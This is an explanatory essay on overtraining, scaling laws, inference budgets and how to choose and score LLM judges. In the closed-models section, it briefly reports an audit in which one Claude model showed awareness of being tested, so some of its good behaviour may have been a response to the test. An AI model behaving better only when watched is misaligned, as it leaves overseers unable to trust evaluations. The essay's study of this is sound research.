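A loss increase of 0.02 nats is also not obviously small. It is four fifths of the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. We need to compare models of equal quality to see how much extra training compute overtraining requires.

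### Minimising lifetime compute at equal quality

Hoffmann and colleagues fix the compute and minimise the loss, whereas Sardana and colleagues fix the loss and find the N and D that minimise 6ND + 2NT. Sardana's team assumes that pretraining loss measures quality, that the developer can estimate T before training, and that models of equal quality attract equal demand.

The next table applies the idea to Chinchilla, using the corrected law. Each row is a model with the same predicted loss as Chinchilla. The last column gives the number of tokens the model must process at inference before the compute it saves equals the extra compute used to train it.

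| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Tokens of use to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 | |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 42 | 1.06 | 0.9 trillion |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3 | 2.5 trillion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,700 | 5.2 | 24 trillion |

The first reductions in size add relatively little training compute. Halving the model adds 30 percent, but halving it again multiplies the new total by four. Under the scaling law, a model below about 11 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla's loss with any amount of text, because its parameter penalty alone exceeds Chinchilla's avoidable loss. Even the 50-billion-parameter model saves compute overall only after about 300 evaluation runs of a million judgments each.

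The best size for a given T satisfies a condition much like the one for training alone:

β × (B/D^β) = α × (A/N^α) × 3D/(3D + T).

The last factor is the share of lifetime compute that goes into training. If nobody uses the model, T is zero, the factor is 1, and the condition is the original one. As T grows, the factor shrinks, so the data penalty must be smaller relative to the parameter penalty. This means training a model with fewer parameters on more tokens. The condition has no general formula for its solution, so Sardana's team solve for N and D numerically. With the corrected law, the half-size model in the table is the best choice at about 9.4 trillion tokens of use, where it uses 25 percent less lifetime compute than Chinchilla.

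Their examples use Hoffmann's original coefficients. A developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use should train a 7-billion-parameter model for longer, which saves 17 percent of the total compute for training and use. For a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens, the best replacement has 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the training data, and saves 28 percent. The advice still holds after correcting the flaw in the original fit. If the 13-billion-parameter model is instead trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the corrected law gives a saving of 28 percent for the same switch to 7 billion.

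One weakness is that Hoffmann's experiments included few runs with very high ratios of tokens to parameters. Sardana's team therefore trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, at 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling as the ratio increased, though only the 150-million-parameter model was trained beyond 1,000 tokens per parameter.

But when the team fitted the Chinchilla formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much the loss would fall with more text. No version of the fit matched the longest runs of the smallest model. The 29 trillion tokens in the table are therefore probably too few, and a developer planning to train that far should run tests at similar ratios first.

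Counting operations also understates the monetary cost of using a model. Chips typically reach 40 to 60 percent of their peak speed during training, and about the same when reading a prompt. When generating text, they can drop to about 1 percent, because the model produces one token at a time and the chip spends most of the time fetching parameters from memory. At 50 percent for reading and 1 percent for generating, a generated token costs as much as 50 prompt tokens. Sardana's team estimate that for 2 trillion tokens of chatbot use, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model needs only 1.3 percent more operations than the best alternative but costs 36 percent more.

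On the same assumptions, a judge that reads 2,500 tokens and writes 500 costs as much as one that reads 27,500 and writes nothing. A million judgments would then cost about 0.65 percent as much as training Chinchilla, if an operation costs the same in training and in use. That is nine times the earlier figure but still small. The estimate is also pessimistic, because the 1 percent figure comes from processing few requests at once, and a researcher with a million cases to grade can process many together.

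### How far developers now overtrain

Developers have trained models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Open-weight models*, a collection of short analyses by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that training tokens per active parameter among open models have grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models were at about 20 times Chinchilla's ratio.

The token counts for the first four models below come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table compiled from developers' reports. Those for Apertus and SmolLM3 come from *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025). Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) states that every size of model in the family was trained on over 30 trillion tokens plus about 5 trillion of higher quality. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026),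 gives 45 trillion tokens of text and images.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
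| Apertus 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 35 trillion | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 35 trillion | 58,000 | 58,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion (16 billion) | 45 trillion | 82 | 2,800 |

The ratio of training tokens to parameters depends heavily on model size, because developers tend to train a whole family of models on the same text. Llama 3.1 405B is within a factor of two of the Chinchilla ratio, while the smallest Qwen3 model is at almost 3,000 times that ratio, far beyond anything Sardana's team tested. Two mixture-of-experts models look ordinary if all their parameters are counted, but heavily overtrained if only the active ones are. Nobody has established which count is right, either here or for the Chinchilla rule itself.

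DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash complicates the count further. It uses 16 billion parameters for each token it writes but only 8 billion for each token it reads, which suits a judge, since judges mostly read. Reading 2,500 tokens and writing 500 takes about 5.6 × 10^13 operations, between a seventh and an eighth of what a dense model of Chinchilla's size would need. (The 552 billion leaves out another 196 billion parameters in a memory module that the model accesses sparsely.)

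Some developers don't give enough information to calculate a ratio. The pre-training section of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes the kinds of data but gives no token count.

### Training a model for repeated sampling

Sardana's calculation treats each request as one attempt. Many systems instead generate several answers to the same question and keep the best. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, ask how to train a model for this kind of use. (Nicholas Roberts also led the 2025 study of factual questions and code.)

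Their measure of success is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a small model solves a problem in 10 percent of attempts. With 20 attempts, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^20 = 88 percent. A model five times larger might solve the problem in 30 percent of attempts, but the same compute allows only four attempts, so its probability of succeeding at least once is lower, at 1 − 0.7^4 = 76 percent.

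Average accuracy isn't enough to make this calculation for a whole benchmark. A model with 10 percent accuracy might solve half the problems 20 percent of the time and the rest never, and then 20 attempts would succeed on only 49 percent of the problems, not 88. The researchers handle this in two ways. One model of the data predicts accuracy directly, using a probability distribution for how p varies between problems. The other predicts a loss, the average of −ln(pass@k), by adding a term to the Chinchilla formula:

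L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

The new term is the penalty for having only k attempts. There are two budgets, one for training (6ND) and one for inference (2Nk, which is the compute per token of output across all the attempts). Fixing both means that a larger model gets fewer training tokens and fewer attempts. At the best size,

α × (A/N^α) = β × (B/D^β) + γ × (G/k^γ).

This is Hoffmann's condition with an extra term on the right-hand side. Each added parameter now reduces the number of samples we can draw as well as the amount of training text, so the best model is smaller than the one Hoffmann's condition gives.

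The team fitted both versions to 106 checkpoints with 5 to 901 million parameters. They took 85 from Porian's experiments and trained 21 more, well into the overtrained range. The eight tasks were four public benchmarks and four sets of simple questions, written by other language models, on facts, arithmetic, cause and effect, and spatial relations. Under both versions, the best model is much smaller and trained on much more text than under Hoffmann's rule. When fitted only to the 85 older checkpoints, the loss version predicted results for the overtrained ones with an average error of 2.8 percent, and the accuracy version with an average error of 8.4 percent. Both versions' predictions were somewhat too optimistic.

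At the largest training budget, 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs, an overtrained model beat the compute-optimal one on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters and about 3,100 training tokens per parameter reached 49.9 percent. The compute-optimal model, with 455 million parameters and about 21 tokens per parameter, reached 27.3 percent.

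In that comparison, the small model gets about 27 attempts and the large one about two. On most of the other tasks, the compute-optimal model had 901 million parameters, and the inference budget was just large enough for it to make one attempt. This is close to the most favourable setting for small models.

The team also calculated pass@k from the probability each model assigned to the exact correct answer, instead of generating and grading answers, so absolute scores on the harder benchmarks are tiny. On ARC-Easy, a set of elementary science questions, the winning score was 0.14 percent. A twofold advantage at that level is weak evidence about models that people would use.

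Fine-tuning reduced the shift towards overtraining but didn't remove it. After one form of fine-tuning on SciQ, another set of science questions, the best overtrained model reached 66.8 percent and the best compute-optimal one 57.6 percent.

It is unclear how much of this holds at a useful scale, because the forecasts extend to 10^25 FLOPs, about 400,000 times the largest training budget in the experiments. The method also keeps its training and inference budgets separate, so its recommendation is the same whether the model will answer ten questions or ten billion. Sardana's method accounts for total use but does not account for repeated attempts. Neither paper provides a calculation that includes both, which a developer would want.

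### Why pass@k says little about judges

Pass@k counts a success if any attempt is right, which is only useful if something can pick out the right one. This is easy for tasks such as programming, where tests can check the code, and formal proof, where a proof checker can confirm the result. For an essay or a piece of legal advice, picking the best attempt is the hard part, and the evaluator has to do it.

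Pass@k is a misleading measure of a judge's verdicts. A judge that chooses between A and B by tossing a coin is useless, but its pass@10 is 1 − 0.5^10 = 99.9 percent, because ten tosses almost always include the correct letter. Repeated verdicts can help if they are combined sensibly, such as by a vote, but pass@k doesn't measure that.

The result is more relevant to the model that writes the answers, although Roberts and colleagues do not count the compute used to choose among them. In the LAMBADA example, a verifier with 1 billion parameters that read all 27 attempts would use about 27 times the whole sampling budget.

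The verifier also makes mistakes, and more attempts give it more chances to make them. Suppose 5 percent of attempts are correct, and the verifier has a true positive rate and a true negative rate of 90 percent. Out of 27 attempts, it accepts on average 1.2 correct answers and 2.6 wrong ones, so most of what it accepts is wrong. A weak generator therefore needs a very good verifier, and the money saved on the generator may have to be spent on the verifier. Roberts's results might be a reason to choose a small generator where checking is cheap and reliable, but they are not a reason to choose a small, overtrained judge.

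### Harder fine-tuning

Overtraining can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3 percent worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2 percent worse on several general benchmarks. It performed about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token version. The team call this effect catastrophic overtraining, although the drop they measured here was small.

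No such drop appeared in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the drop in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500, so larger models might show it too if trained on more text.

The explanation concerns how much a model suffers when something moves its parameters. Suppose fine-tuning changes the parameters by a list of amounts Δ. Near the end of pretraining the loss is almost flat to first order, so, as Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, show, the rise in pretraining loss is roughly

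½ × (length of Δ)² × (curvature of the loss in the direction of Δ).

A model in a sharp, high-curvature valley therefore forgets more than a model in a wide one when its parameters change by the same amount. Springer and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the parameters of small models. The same noise did more harm to models that had been pretrained longer. Early in pretraining, the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, but later the reverse is true. Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate reduces the damage but can leave the model worse at the new task.

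Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the main cause of catastrophic overtraining is the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining, not the number of tokens. Their best evidence is SmolLM3, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowered it only at the end. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase, then rose abruptly, along with forgetting, when the learning rate fell.

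This explanation is persuasive for OLMo-1B, where later checkpoints also had lower learning rates, but it is probably incomplete. In Springer's smaller experiments, the learning rate fell to zero in every run, regardless of length, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. Watts's team saw the same growth in their ordinary 60-million-parameter models. Rofin and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

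Either way, forgetting can be reduced. Rofin's team recommend the smallest fine-tuning learning rate that still gives good results on the new task. Watts and colleagues instead change pretraining, using an optimiser that calculates each update from nearby weights with a higher loss. This steers the model towards weights where small changes raise the loss less. The optimiser roughly doubles the computation per step, but using it only near the end of pretraining is enough. They applied it for 50 billion tokens to a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had already been trained on 4 trillion. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model forgot 31 percent less than one pretrained with the standard recipe.

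### Low-precision storage

Quantisation means storing each parameter in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. This rounding changes the parameters slightly, which raises the model's loss. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) reports that the increase grows with the number of training tokens, and exponentially as the number of bits falls. The increase is smaller for larger models trained on the same amount of text. Beyond some point, extra training would make the quantised model worse even while the original improves. This would be a problem for anyone who overtrains a small model to save money, since they are likely to want to quantise it too.

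Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues dispute that token count is the main cause. In SmolLM3, the error from quantisation barely changed over about 10 trillion tokens, then jumped when the learning rate fell. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model on different numbers of tokens, up to 100 billion, with the same constant-then-falling schedule, and the error after quantisation was similar each time. A 70-million-parameter model still got somewhat worse with more tokens, though more slowly than under the cosine schedule of the earlier work. Averaging the parameters of several checkpoints also reduced the error.

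So a high ratio of tokens to parameters is a reason to test a quantised model rather than reject it. Watts's optimiser cut the loss of ability from 4-bit storage by 40 percent, and some developers now account for quantisation during training. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes versions trained this way, in which the 31-billion-parameter model takes up 19.2 gigabytes instead of 64, with what Google DeepMind calls minimal impact on quality. Anyone planning to run a judge at 4 bits should still measure its grading accuracy at that precision, because the published comparisons use general benchmarks and pretraining loss.

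### Forgetting leaked test questions

Overtraining can help a model forget benchmark questions that leaked into its training data, which is an advantage if the model will be tested. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) deliberately put benchmark questions into training data. A 774-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter scored about 15 points higher on questions it had seen four times than on new ones. A 124-million-parameter model saw leaked questions early in a much longer run. After training on about five times the Chinchilla amount of further clean text, it did not score measurably higher on the leaked questions than on new ones, even when it had seen them 144 times.

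The team found a similar pattern in OLMo-7B. Training an intermediate checkpoint on benchmark questions repeated four times raised accuracy by 17 points, and the next 13 percent of the remaining training removed 87 percent of that gain. However, a high ratio of tokens to parameters doesn't guarantee a test unaffected by contamination, because the model has little time to forget questions that leak into the final stage of pretraining or into post-training.

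## Selecting models to test when comparing sizes

Researchers often evaluate models to find out whether some ability or fault changes with scale. Parameter count alone is a poor measure of scale. Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but scores lower on most benchmarks, probably mainly because it was trained on much less text.

### Fixed tokens or a fixed ratio

Pythia and Cerebras-GPT are families of open models trained on the Pile. Pythia's developers trained every size on 299.9 billion tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter falls as the models get larger. Cerebras Systems followed Hoffmann's rule instead, using about 20 tokens per parameter at all seven sizes of Cerebras-GPT, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. In *Cerebras-GPT*, Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) tested both families on the same seven common-sense tasks and converted the losses to a common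 vocabulary.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOPs) | Loss on the Pile | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 300 billion | 107 | 6.1 × 10^21 | 1.720 | 51.3% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 43 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 1.626 | 54.0% |
| Pythia 12B | 300 billion | 25 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 1.582 | 56.2% |
| Cerebras-GPT 2.7B | 53 billion | 20 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 1.834 | 46.2% |
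| Cerebras-GPT 6.7B | 133 billion | 20 | 6.3 × 10^21 | 1.704 | 51.2% |
| Cerebras-GPT 13B | 257 billion | 20 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 1.572 | 57.0% |

In each family, the largest model listed has between four and five times as many parameters as the smallest. Accuracy rises by 4.9 points from the smallest to the largest in Pythia and by 10.8 points in Cerebras-GPT. The Pythia gain comes from adding parameters while the text stays the same, so only the parameter penalty in the Chinchilla formula changes. The largest Cerebras-GPT model used 21 times as much training compute as the smallest, partly for more parameters and partly for more text. By the corrected Chinchilla law, about half of the predicted fall in loss between the 2.7B and 13B Cerebras-GPT models comes from the extra text.

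Mixing the families would make this worse. Pythia 2.8B beats Cerebras-GPT 2.7B by 5.1 points at almost the same size, a gap as large as the whole size effect within Pythia. A researcher who compared Cerebras-GPT 2.7B with Pythia 12B would attribute a 10-point difference to size, although about half of it is due to training text.

Plotting accuracy against compute removes most of the disagreement between the two families. Pythia 2.8B and Cerebras-GPT 6.7B took nearly the same compute and scored within 0.1 points of each other, although the second has 2.4 times as many parameters. From the smallest to the largest model listed, both families gain about 8.2 points per tenfold increase in compute. The slopes match this closely partly by luck, since each comes from only two models. They would probably differ more at small sizes, where a fixed-token family uses a lot of compute on text that improves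 the model very little. At 111 million parameters, Pythia's 300 billion tokens would be 2,700 per parameter.

The choice between the designs depends on the research question. A fixed-token family suits a study of memorisation, because every model has had the same exposure to each passage. In a fixed-ratio family, the larger models are also trained on more text, so they might recall more obscure facts only because the extra text contained them. A fixed-ratio family is better for estimating what a developer would gain by using a larger training budget sensibly.

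In model families trained on a fixed number of tokens, the small models are heavily overtrained and the large ones are not, so anything that overtraining affects will seem to vary with size. For example, if the small models lose more ability when fine-tuned or quantised, the cause might be their higher number of tokens per parameter rather than their size.

Two sizes are too few in either family. On WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, Pythia's three models scored 61.2, 61.1 and 64.5 percent. Someone who tested only the first two would conclude that size made no difference. Dey's team also found substantial scatter around the trend in their main series. Some training settings, such as learning-rate decay, also differed between sizes, so a break in the trend between two neighbouring models is weak evidence that size caused it.

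To separate the effects of model size and the amount of training text properly, a researcher needs a grid of models that vary in both, like those used to fit scaling laws. Using checkpoints saved during training instead takes less compute, but their learning rate has not yet decayed.

Both families are also old and weak by 2026 standards. Qwen3 is newer and close to the fixed-token design, but its released chat models have been post-trained, so their post-training must also be comparable across sizes.

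### Trends that reverse

A clear trend across a narrow range of models may not continue outside that range. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that began in 2022, collected tasks on which larger models did worse, and eleven of the entries won prizes. Wei, Kim and colleagues then tested the eleven winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), using Google's PaLM models, which went up to 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of the models in the contest. Performance kept falling as the models grew on only four tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it improved.

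One proposed explanation for U-shaped scaling, where performance falls and then recovers as models grow, is that the task contains an easier, distracting task. Suppose the instruction is to finish a well-known proverb with a different last word. A small model can do neither task and guesses. A medium model has learned the proverb and gives the usual ending, which is wrong. A large model follows the instruction. This hypothesis fits the U shape well and would apply equally to faults such as bias. A bias that grows from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters could shrink again by 500 billion. Researchers should therefore test the most capable models they can get and report the range of compute the finding covers.

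### Which axis to plot

Parameter count is the right axis for questions about a model's capacity or running cost, provided all the models were trained on the same text. Training compute is better for forecasting the results of larger compute budgets, provided the models come from a similar period and use similar methods. A 2023 model and a 2026 model trained with equal compute can perform very differently, because developers have found better ways to use it.

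Pretraining loss works for comparing base models trained on the same data, but even modest changes to the data make it less reliable. Dey's team also tested three Pythia models trained on a version of the Pile with duplicates removed. All three had slightly higher loss on the Pile than the originals, but also slightly higher average accuracy.

Loss also doesn't reflect post-training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's pretraining losses and proposed using the measure to compare developers' models. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with Anthropic's losses and a list of objections. The strongest objection uses OpenAI's figures, which appear below as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability score is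 Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 had large-scale reinforcement learning and score far higher than a third model with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores below o1 and o3. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, from 3.5 to 3.7, all have a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives a floor for a model's capability but no ceiling.

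Researchers also cannot plot OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on the same loss axis. OpenAI measured loss on its own held-out code, as Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, while Anthropic used different data. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokeniser also splits text into more pieces per word, which lowers the loss per token.

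That leaves a general capability score, which is usually the best axis for finished models from several developers. The notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe how the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a common form of it, a model with capability c has an expected score on a benchmark of

1/(1 + e^(−a(c − d))),

where d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. Fitting all the values of a, c and d together puts every model on one scale, even if no two models took the same set of tests.

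In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto predicted task performance without training any language models themselves. They reduced the benchmark scores of about 100 public models to a few underlying capabilities, then used those to predict performance on other tasks. They argue that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn training compute into capability, so families that form separate lines when performance is plotted against compute can fall on one line when it is plotted against these capabilities.

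However, a capability axis can't show what caused a change. If sycophancy rises with the capability score, the reason might be size, data or reinforcement learning. The comparison can also become circular if the score includes the ability being studied. A study of mathematical skill, for example, should leave mathematics benchmarks out of the score.

### Closed models

Parameter counts and training compute are mostly unavailable for closed models. Labs usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports, and outside estimates are unreliable. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

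The estimates can change a lot after one piece of news. Vladimir Nesov, a forum commenter, had put the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 FLOPs. After the disclosure, he replied to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* with new guesses of 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion, and 60 tokens per parameter instead of 120. By the 6ND formula, these give 7 × 10^25 FLOPs, about a quarter of his earlier estimate. Anyone who had plotted an ability against the earlier estimate would have put the point in the wrong place, and no error bar would have been wide enough to show the error.

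Version numbers don't indicate a model's size either. Each earlier GPT release was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how GPT-5 didn't follow this pattern.

Researchers sometimes know the order of models' sizes but not the sizes themselves. Kaplan's post includes an automated audit of misaligned behaviour in four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time. 机器之心 gives the scores, in order of increasing base size and strength, as 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. This is about as well controlled as a size comparison between closed models gets. It supports the claim that models with larger bases misbehave less, but it can't show how quickly misbehaviour falls with size, because nobody outside the company knows how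 much the models differ in size. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so some of its good behaviour may have been a response to the test.

### Matching inference budgets

A well-chosen set of models can still show the wrong trend if the test stops some of them too early. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, measured the size of this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with far more tokens than usual. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and when the context grew too long, a summary replaced the older part.

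| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

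The gains in software were small partly because the budgets were already generous. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models got over 600 times as many tokens and still barely improved. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it covers only 12 problems and differs widely between models.

The extra tokens did not help all models equally, which matters for comparisons. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept improving. A test capped at 1 million tokens would therefore understate the progress between generations. McFadyen's team advise evaluators to report performance as a curve over inference compute, state the rules of the test, and compare generations at matched budgets across a wide range.

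Results depend on the scoring and feedback rules as well as the budget. The team counted a run as successful if any submission was correct, which is close to pass@k. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and by 8.3 points when they weren't.

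The study compared model generations, but the advice also applies to comparing sizes. A tight cap on attempt length hides part of the size effect if larger models make better use of long attempts, and exaggerates it if small models can reach the same answers more slowly. Testing with several caps shows which is happening.

A researcher comparing sizes also has to decide whether to match tokens or operations. McFadyen's budgets are in tokens, and a model with N parameters uses about 2N operations per token, so the larger model gets more compute when tokens are equal. For every 1,000 tokens that Pythia 12B processes, Pythia 2.8B could process about 4,300 with the same number of operations. Matching tokens is reasonable for testing what each model can do in an attempt of a given length, but matching operations is fairer for choosing which size to deploy. With closed models, N is unknown, so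 researchers can only match tokens, though they can use the price of a run as a rough proxy for its compute.

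## Whether larger models make better judges

Within a family of models, larger ones usually make better judges, but how much better depends on the grading task. A small judge with an answer key can grade nearly as well as a large one. A stronger model helps more when the judge has to work out the right answer itself, except on problems that nearly every model gets wrong. Size is a poor guide for choosing between judges from different families, because the models also differ in training data and post-training.

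### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest way to score a judge is to measure how often its verdict matches the correct label, which comes from a person or an answer key. A useless judge can score well on this measure. If 80 out of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the labels 80 percent of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

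Here p_o is the fraction of the judge's verdicts that match the labels, and p_e is the fraction that would match by chance, given how often each verdict appears in the judge's output and in the labels. For the judge that accepts everything, p_e = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, the same as p_o, so kappa is zero.

Suppose a second judge accepts 74 of the 80 correct answers and rejects 14 of the 20 wrong ones. It agrees with the labels 88 percent of the time. It accepts 80 answers in total, so p_e = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is 0.20/0.32 = 0.625, where 1 is perfect agreement. The second judge is only 8 points ahead on raw agreement, but its kappa is far higher because it rejects most of the wrong answers.

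### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models from nine providers as judges on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot replies, in which experts chose the better reply or called a tie. JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. The table gives kappas for eight of the judges.

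| Judge | Released | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 0.392 | 0.271 | 0.679 |
| GPT-oss 120B | August 2025 | 0.441 | 0.687 | 0.880 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
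| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |

On JudgeBench, Llama 3.3 70B does no better than Qwen 3 8B, which has about a ninth as many parameters. Both judges agree with the labels on about 65 percent of pairs (guessing would get about 50). With only 350 pairs, each kappa has a standard error of about 0.05, so the test could have missed a modest difference in either direction. Llama's kappa is higher on the other two benchmarks, by 0.06 on MT-Bench and 0.15 on RewardBench. Its extra parameters seem to help with ordinary comparisons but not with the hard ones in JudgeBench.

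Claude Opus 4.6 is far better on the same pairs, but Anthropic hasn't published its size, so its kappa of 0.875 is little evidence about the effect of parameter count. Newer training seems to matter at least as much as size among the OpenAI models. GPT-4.1-mini, presumably much smaller than GPT-4o, scores 0.466 on JudgeBench against GPT-4o's 0.309. Norman's team also switched off or limited the models' reasoning wherever they could, so judges that normally reason at length might score higher with it fully enabled.

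The 21 judges differ little on MT-Bench, where their kappas range from 0.376 to 0.511. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 are within 0.006 of each other on MT-Bench, though their JudgeBench kappas rise from 0.309 to 0.606. MT-Bench labels are expert preferences, and a judge that is better at finding errors won't necessarily share those preferences.

These low kappas go with raw agreement of 79 to 85 percent. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the explanation for the gap, can account for only part of it. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, which would give Gemini 3.1 Pro, with raw agreement of 84.9 percent, a kappa of 0.77 instead of 0.51. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out every pair that the experts called a tie.

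Because the MT-Bench scores are so close together, rankings change a lot between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B falls 15 places, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but its table of ranks gives 15. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are near the top on all three benchmarks.

### Position bias

A judge comparing two replies may favour whichever comes first or second. To measure this bias, Norman's team showed the judges each MT-Bench pair in both orders and calculated how far the first position's share of wins was from 50 percent. The bias was 19.2 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B, the highest of the 21 judges, and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6.

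Small and cheap models tended to be worse judges, with many exceptions. For example, GPT-5.4 had a bias of 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for the much older GPT-4o-mini.

A judge that favours the first reply on some pairs and the second on others can still have an average bias near zero. The flip rate measures this inconsistency as the share of pairs where swapping the replies changes the verdict. MiniMax M2.7 had an average bias of only 2.0 points but flipped on 18.1 percent of MT-Bench pairs.

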